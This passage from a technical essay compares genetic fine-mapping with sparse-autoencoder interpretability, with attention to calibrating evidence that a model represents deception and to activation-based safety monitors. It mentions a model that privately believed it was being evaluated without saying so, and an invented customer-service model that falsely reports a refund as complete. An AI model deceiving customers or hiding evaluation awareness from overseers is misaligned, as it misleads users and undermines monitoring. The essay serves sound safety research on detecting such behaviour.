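| 5 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 7 |

The coverage of SuSiE's credible sets stays fairly close to 95%, but it falls with each added causal variant, and when there are five, SuSiE misses most of them. A variant outside every credible set may therefore still be causal.

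SuSiE can also miss strong effects that cancel each other out. Wang and colleagues built a series of measurements whose average shifts and soon shifts back. Adding either shift alone makes the fit worse, so SuSiE, which changes one effect at a time, found neither. When they started SuSiE from the correct answer, it kept both shifts and reached a much better value of its objective. Features in superposition can cancel in a similar way.

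All these simulations generated the trait from a few causes plus independent noise, as SuSiE assumes.

### The replication failure rate

We have no list of the true causes of real traits, so Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, tested whether the probabilities held up with more data. They compared fine-mapping results for ten traits, including height and cholesterol, from 366,194 people in the UK Biobank with results from random subsamples of 100,000 of these people. Among variants with an inclusion probability above 0.9 in a subsample, the replication failure rate is the share whose probability fell below 0.1 in the full cohort.

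Some failures are expected even if the probabilities are calibrated. The stated probabilities implied that about 1.8% of SuSiE's high-probability variants would be non-causal, and 2.0% of those from FINEMAP, another widely used Bayesian program. The replication failure rates were 15% for SuSiE and 12% for FINEMAP. In simulations where the model was correct, the observed and expected rates agreed closely.

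When a result fails to replicate, the mistake may be in the analysis of the full cohort rather than the first one, so Cui and colleagues checked where the variants lay in the genome. Variants that failed to replicate were less likely than those that replicated to lie in DNA that codes for proteins or probably regulates genes, which suggests that many were false positives. But they were more likely to lie there than variants in general, so some were probably real causes that were wrongly rejected in the full analysis.

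A similar test for an SAE could compute inclusion probabilities from a random quarter of an activation vector's entries and compare them with the probabilities from all the entries. It would work only for strong features, because a score of 10 from the full vector drops to about 5 when only a quarter of the entries are used. Both calculations would use the same dictionary, so a low failure rate would not show that the dictionary is right.

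### Many small effects

To find the cause of the overconfidence, Cui and colleagues simulated traits for 149,630 people and violated SuSiE's assumptions in several ways. Genotype errors, causal variants missing from the data and unrealistic assumptions about effect sizes caused little overconfidence, but small effects spread over many variants caused much more. In one setting, 1% of all variants had small effects that together accounted for 75% of the trait's heritability. Only about 80% of the variants with an inclusion probability of at least 0.9 were causal, compared with the 97% that the probabilities implied. This comparison counted variants with small effects as causal, so the shortfall did not come from excluding them.

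Ancestry differences between groups of people were harder to rule out as a cause of miscalibration. They caused none with the software Cui and colleagues normally use to compute associations, but they caused some with ordinary least squares.

*Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf*, a worked example from SuSiE's developers at the Stephens Lab, shows how small effects produce false positives. The simulated data have 1,000 people and 5,000 variants, including 23 causal variants, most of them weak. Four of the five credible sets that standard SuSiE reported contained no causal variant. The top variant in one of these false sets had an association score of 3.89 but no effect. It had a correlation of 0.80 with a weak causal variant and much smaller correlations with several stronger ones, and most of their contributions happened to push its score in the same direction. In superposition, overlapping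 features cause the same kind of interference.

The purity filter did not solve this problem. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 still left three sets, because the variants in a false set can be highly correlated with each other.

Cui and colleagues' solution, SuSiE-inf, gives every variant a small effect in addition to the sparse ones:

y = X(b + a) + noise

Each entry of the vector a comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and a variance τ² that the program estimates from the data. Averaging over a changes the noise covariance from σ²I to σ²I + τ²XXᵀ. This adds more background variance in directions that many variants share, so more evidence is needed to attribute a signal there to a single variant.

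On the UK Biobank data, SuSiE-inf had a much lower replication failure rate than SuSiE, though the rate was still higher than in ideal simulations. It also reported 42% fewer credible sets. Variants that received a high probability only from SuSiE-inf were more often in functionally important DNA than those that received one only from SuSiE.

In the worked example, SuSiE-inf reported a single credible set, which correctly contained the variant with the largest effect. SuSiE had missed that variant because other variants almost completely masked its association with the trait. However, SuSiE-inf missed the one true signal that SuSiE had found. A newer version, SuSiE-ash, estimates the distribution of the background effects more flexibly. It found three sets, all correct, but missed the variant with the largest effect. *SuSiE 2.0* (McCreight, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in broader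 tests SuSiE-ash cut the share of false discoveries by a factor of 1.5 to 3 while maintaining power.

SuSiE-inf's correction may help less with an SAE than in genetics. Correlated variants concentrate the background in a few directions, but a large dictionary can spread it over nearly all directions. For 524,288 random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the background variance in the strongest direction would be only about 1.3 times that in the weakest. The correction would then amount to raising the noise level, which a model that learns its noise level already does. Learned dictionaries are not random, however, and a few dense directions in the activations can cause many false positives, as in the calibration example with a missing background. Estimating the background directly from what the dictionary leaves unexplained on millions of tokens may work better. A geneticist studying one trait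 can't do this because they have only one vector of trait values.

### Missing data and small samples

Large genetic studies often pool several cohorts, and some variants have data from only some of the cohorts. *FINEMAP-miss* (Kartau and Pirinen, 2025) simulated pooled studies in which a fifth of the variants lacked data from at least one cohort. Standard FINEMAP was severely miscalibrated because it treated all the association scores as if they came from the same people.

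Estimating the missing results before running FINEMAP or SuSiE worked well for 200,000 people but less well for a million. In simulations with one poorly measured causal variant, FINEMAP's highest inclusion probability for any non-causal variant averaged 0.05 in the smaller study and 0.41 in the larger one. For SuSiE, the average rose from 0.05 to 0.17. With Kartau and Pirinen's own method, which models the missing data, it stayed near 0.05 in both. More data reduces random noise but not errors in the model, so those errors can look like strong evidence.

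Errors in a dictionary can have an effect similar to that of missing entries, even though an activation vector has none. Suppose a feature has strength 10, and its learned vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction. The learned vector leaves 4.4 units unexplained. With the settings of the one-latent example, another latent pointing exactly in the leftover direction would get an inclusion probability of 0.94, even though its own feature is absent. The same dictionary error would be almost harmless for a feature of strength 3.

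Denault and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in residual variances improves calibration for fine-mapping*, found that the original SuSiE procedure produces substantially more false positives in small samples. Stephens Lab's *Accounting for uncertainty in residual variances for small sample studies*, an example based on their work, applied SuSiE to 47 people and 7,430 variants. SuSiE reported ten credible sets, the maximum allowed, and attributed 99.95% of the variation in the trait to them. It had estimated the noise as almost zero and then treated chance patterns as real effects.

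A version that accounts for uncertainty about the noise level returned one set. But that run was limited to one effect, so the example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new treatment of noise.

An activation vector with 2,304 entries has 524,288 candidate latents, which is even more candidates per measurement. A model that estimated the noise separately for every token could fail in the same way. Estimating one noise level from many tokens avoids this, as long as the noise doesn't vary much between them.

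### How far the analogy goes

Fine-mapping and sparse coding both involve choosing between correlated candidates, and in both, a dense remainder can be mistaken for sparse effects. But geneticists measure the matrix X, while interpretability researchers must learn D. The closest parallel in genetics to learning D is fine-mapping from published summaries, where researchers lack the original genotypes and estimate the correlations between variants from a reference panel of other people. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model*, found that estimates of the noise level were sometimes very inaccurate here, and recommend setting it to a fixed value instead. A coding error in one variant was enough to make the results inaccurate. In the simulations in *Inferring on Joint Associations From Marginal Associations and a Reference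 Sample* (2026), even a well-matched panel reduced accuracy, especially if it was small.

A learned dictionary is probably worse than a reference panel. Geneticists can improve a panel by measuring more people from the right population, and they know which variant each column describes. Collecting more activation vectors doesn't guarantee that a dictionary matches the network's features.

A causal variant also has a position in the genome, and changing it would affect the trait whether or not SuSiE listed it, whereas a latent exists only because a particular training run produced it. One dictionary may have a single latent for science while another has separate latents for physics and biology. The inclusion probabilities can be correct for both dictionaries, even though neither set of latents is the true one.

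Inclusion probabilities in genetics also depend on the list of candidates. *Resolving Cattle GWAS Loci*, a 2026 review, describes fine-mapping output in cattle as a probability model over the variants supplied, and warns that running several programs on the same incomplete list does not produce independent evidence. Running several inference methods on one SAE dictionary has the same weakness. But geneticists can extend their list by sequencing more DNA, and they can test a variant in people outside the original study, while running an SAE on new text only tests the same latents again.

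## From an activation probability to an interpretability claim

An inclusion probability applies to one latent on one input. Interpretability researchers usually want to make broader claims, such as "the model represents deception here and acts on it", and companies have begun to use such claims in safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team now works on catching misaligned behaviour from a model's activations and on investigating incidents afterwards. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

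### Four parts of one claim

When the evidence for the deception claim is an active latent, the claim holds only if four things are true.

1. The dictionary contains the right direction, meaning that the latent's vector matches a direction the network uses.
2. The latent is active on this token.
3. Its label is correct, so that its activity indicates deception and not, for example, fiction about liars.
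4. The activation affects what the model does.

The inclusion probability, P(zᵢ ≠ 0 | x, D), is the probability that feature i is active on input x, given the dictionary D. It covers only the second part of the claim and assumes the first, because it is conditioned on D. The formula doesn't include the feature's label or the later layers of the network.

Suppose a researcher gives the dictionary vector a 0.7 probability of being right. If it is right, the latent has an inclusion probability of 0.9, and if the latent is also active, the label has a 0.8 probability of being correct. The probability that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.50. We can multiply these probabilities because each is conditional on the parts before it. If the activation has a 0.6 probability of affecting the output when all three hold, the whole claim has a probability of about 0.30.

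Certainty that the latent is active would raise the 0.50 only to 0.56, while raising the probability of the dictionary vector from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the 0.50 to 0.65. The 0.50 is the probability that the claim is right for the reason given. The other 0.50 is not the probability that deception is absent, because the model might represent deception along a direction that the dictionary lacks.

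### How much dictionaries differ between seeds

One way to test the first part is to retrain the SAE from a different random seed and look for the same latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

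Training SAEs with more seeds shows which latents are unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. The average was about 75%, but few latents were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

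A cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient, so reappearance is weaker evidence than it seems. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either.

The unstable latents are less important to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of stable latents and sets of unstable ones four times as large, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Automatic labels mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones. A latent for deception in general would probably be one of the more stable ones, but a researcher would have to check.

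Unstable latents may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span much the same subspace, even though the individual vectors differ. Each SAE seems to learn its own axes for that subspace. "The activation vector has a large component in this subspace" could therefore be a reproducible claim even when "latent 4,012 is active" is not. An inclusion probability for latent 4,012, however precise, would describe an axis that the next training run would not reproduce.

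Training can reduce the disagreement between seeds. *Unstable Features* also describes SAEs built from a pool of latents that reappear across seeds. After some tuning, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the separate weights of the encoder and decoder, and reports better agreement when training aligns the two. But agreement can also be an artefact of shared initialisation, which the same paper gives as the reason the earlier archetypal SAE appeared stable.

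### How often the label is right

Labels are least reliable where activations are weak. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* describes a latent in a small language model that fires inside Python documentation strings when its activation is in the top 70% of its range. Its weakest activations occur in many kinds of text. The label "Python documentation" would be wrong for one of these tokens even if an inclusion probability of 0.99 is correct.

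In the same paper, the researchers tried to remove the problem by forcing every active latent to the value 1. The average interpretability score rose, but some of the new latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. When the researchers weighted latents by how often they fire, the binary latents scored slightly worse than ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the uninterpretable information had moved from weak activations into these very frequent latents.

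A good label score does not show that the latent fires whenever its concept is present. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between label score and how reliably a latent fires on its concept, in an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. One known cause of missed activations is absorption, where narrower latents fire instead. Label scores are also weak evidence of what a model has learned. Thomas Heap and others obtained plausible automatic labels for SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language.

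Rewording a text affects rare latents most. In the paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues, latents that were active on at least half of the inputs stayed active after rewording 95.6% to 99.8% of the time. Rare latents did so 65% of the time in the smallest SAE and 59% in a larger one with more active latents. Adding a training objective that keeps the original text's latents ranked above their competitors raised the rate for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. Better training can therefore remove some errors that a posterior would only represent as uncertainty.

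### Whether the latent affects behaviour

Evidence that a latent is active whenever a model behaves in some way does not show that the latent causes the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal. If activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result identifies the mechanism of refusal or shows that the effect will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak.

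A latent can predict a model's output well but have little effect on it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked latents by how well they predicted Gemma 2 9B's answer to "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked latent hardly changed that probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but they found a similar mismatch across eleven tasks and four pairs of models and SAEs. Among latents whose removal changed the output at all, a linear probe fitted to activations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 17% to 35% of cases. The gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt, was correct in 91% to 97%.

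Their explanation is that natural prompts vary the activations in only some directions. Two networks could give the same output on every observed prompt and still respond differently when a researcher changes the activations in another direction. Without further assumptions, no statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs, including an inclusion probability, can distinguish the two networks. The gradient can, because it is computed from the network itself.

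Researchers often look beyond single latents for a circuit, a small set of connected components responsible for a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the analysis is repeated. They used three standard tasks and three models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They drew 100 new data sets by resampling the original examples with replacement (the bootstrap) and found a circuit for each. The average Jaccard overlap between the connections of two circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

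Changing the method had larger effects. On a task about comparing years, two settings of one algorithm gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Their answers differed from the full model's about equally often (20% and 19%), so that measure of accuracy could not be used to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled data sets. They also propose reporting a posterior distribution over circuits, with the resampled circuits as a first approximation. Resampling would capture the effect of limited data but not the effect of the choice of algorithm, which mattered more here.

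Confidence intervals are simpler for the effect of one specified intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats measuring this effect as estimating an average. The researcher states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, draws samples from both, and scores each run between 0 and 1. A standard bound requires 738 runs for a 95% interval of ±0.05, if the researcher fixes that number in advance. A researcher who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good needs a wider interval. After 1,000 runs, the half-width is 0.043 for a fixed sample and 0.095 for a simple version that remains valid at every check. Asiaee also gives a more efficient version that needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in the paper's experiments.

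These intervals apply only to the average over the stated inputs and interventions, not to any single case. Suppose a simplified description of a model matches its behaviour on 96% of ordinary inputs but never on deceptive ones, which make up 1% of the total. Its average score is still 0.95, and a narrow interval around 0.95 would be correct but useless to someone who cares about deception. Changing the mix of inputs or making the interventions more severe changes the quantity being estimated. An interval also can't correct a wrong label, since intervening on a latent labelled "deception" tests the latent's vector whether or not that vector represents deception.

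### The case for posterior uncertainty

A posterior is most useful for claims that a feature is absent. An ordinary SAE outputs zero both when the evidence rules a feature out and when the feature falls just short of the cutoff. An inclusion probability distinguishes these cases, and we can sum it over the tokens in a response. If a deception latent has a 0.02 probability of being active on each of 200 tokens, the expected number of active tokens is four, so 200 zeros from an ordinary SAE would not justify reporting "no deception in this response".

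The model behind the posterior also determines how strong an activation must be for a low inclusion probability to be good evidence against it. In the one-latent example, the inclusion probability passes one half at a score of 3.57. A feature of strength 5.2 would exceed that score 95% of the time, but one of strength 3 would do so only 28% of the time. A low probability is therefore good evidence against a strong activation but poor evidence against a weak one. It supports a claim about deception only if the latent reliably responds to deception, and the sensitivity tests show that it often doesn't.

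The second good use of activation probabilities is for latents that overlap. If the tied pair in the earlier two-latent example stood for deception and fiction, a tool that had to report only one would report deception about half of the time. Reporting both, as a credible set does, would show an investigator which alternative to rule out next.

A posterior over strength can also be combined with data on how often the label fits at each strength. For the Arabic-script latent in *Towards Monosemanticity*, 25% of the weakest activations were on Arabic tokens, compared with 98% of the strong ones. If the posterior gives a probability of 0.1 to the latent being off, 0.4 to it being weakly active and 0.5 to it being strongly active, the probability that the label applies is about 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.59. Reporting only the inclusion probability of 0.9 would considerably overstate how likely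 the label is to apply. The 0.59 is an approximation because it applies rates measured on encoder outputs to the true strengths.

Weighing a monitor's errors also requires probabilities. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a human review, which always gives the right answer, 50 to letting a deceptive action through, and 10 to blocking a harmless one. If the probability of deception is p, the expected loss is 50p for ignoring the case, 1 for reviewing it and 10(1 − p) for blocking it. To minimize expected loss, the monitor should ignore cases with p below 0.02, block those above 0.9, and send the rest to a person.

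Overconfidence does the most harm here because it keeps cases from reaching the reviewer. In the two-latent example, mean-field inference gives one latent a probability below 0.01 when the correct value is 0.43. If that is the deception latent, the monitor fails to flag a case that a person should have seen. The p in these rules must also be the probability of deception itself. With probabilities of 0.7 for the dictionary and 0.8 for the label, an inclusion probability of 0.43 contributes only 0.24, which is still high enough to require a review.

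### The case against

All of these uses require probabilities that are close to correct, and a wrong model can make them badly wrong without any visible sign. This happened with the missing background in the calibration example and with the many small effects in genetics. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general lesson of the field: a method can estimate well without quantifying its uncertainty correctly. If an SAE outputs "0.97" instead of just "active", readers may think someone has measured its reliability, and they will be tempted to apply the number to the whole claim about deception.

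Training more SAEs may also be a better use of the same computing time. In the time it takes to train BeFOND's largest dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, a researcher could train 14 BatchTopK SAEs on the same amount of data and see which latents reappear. Ten extra seeds are enough for a rough answer. A latent that reappears 95% of the time will match in at least eight of the ten with probability 0.99, and one that reappears 5% of the time will match in at most two with the same probability. Retraining addresses the weakest part of the example claim, which a posterior for a single dictionary does not.

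Labelled examples test the second and third parts together. If researchers check 200 tokens on which the latent fires at a given strength and find deception in 160, the label holds for an estimated 80% of such tokens, with a 95% interval of 74% to 85%. This rate already accounts for the encoder's false activations. With enough labels, researchers may not need a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons as detectors of harmful text without training anything. The neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Once calibrated on held-out labels, such a classifier gives the probability of the concept directly.

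The weakness of this argument is that labels exist only for problems someone has thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated activations into text during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this, and they confirmed their findings with other methods. Such confirmation can support a claim more strongly than a better posterior can. If the probability that a model represents deception is 0.50, a positive result from an independent test that detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others raises it to 0.89. Perfect knowledge of which latents are active raised the same probability to only 0.56.

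Inclusion probabilities therefore look most useful late in an investigation, for a latent that reappears across seeds, has a tested label, and overlaps with another latent that would support a different interpretation. There is little reason to compute them for a latent that meets neither of the first two conditions.

### A reporting checklist

Joshi and colleagues recommend that every interpretability claim state the quantity it is about, the interventions behind it, and the alternative explanations that the evidence can't exclude. The checklist below applies this to claims about latents. In the invented example in the second column, a customer-service model told a customer that a refund had gone through, although the payment tool had returned an error. An investigator claims that the model represented deception and acted on it.

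| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and its scope | Deception latent active on the token "refunded" in one response, and responsible for the false statement |
| Dictionary: size, number of seeds, matching rule | 65,536 latents; match with cosine above 0.9 in 9 of 10 other seeds; investigator's probability that the direction is right, 0.7 |
| Inclusion probability, with the inference method and assumptions | 0.90, from Gibbs sampling on a shortlist of 200 latents; prior rate and noise level estimated from 50 million tokens |
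| Calibration in that range | On artificial data with similar overlap, 88% of latents given 0.85 to 0.95 were active |
| Overlapping alternatives | A latent for fiction, cosine 0.6, inclusion probability 0.07 |
| Label: correct activations at this strength | 160 of 200 labelled tokens (0.74 to 0.85) |
| Label: missed cases | Fired on 62 of 100 deceptive passages, so silence is weak evidence of honesty |
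| Average effect: intervention, inputs, score, interval | Latent set to zero in 740 simulated failed refunds with false statements, number fixed in advance; the false statement disappeared in 31% (0.26 to 0.36), compared with 4% for an unrelated latent |
| Effect in this case | False statement remained when the investigator reran the response without the latent |
| Circuit stability, if the claim involves a circuit | No circuit claimed |
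| What the evidence can't exclude | Deception represented along another direction; a latent that tracks failed payments instead of deception |

The first three parts multiply to about 0.50, so the investigator can report an even chance that the model represented deception on that token. The average effect shows that the latent contributes to false statements in some failed refunds. But the model made the same false statement in this response without the latent, so the average effect doesn't support adding "and acted on it" here.
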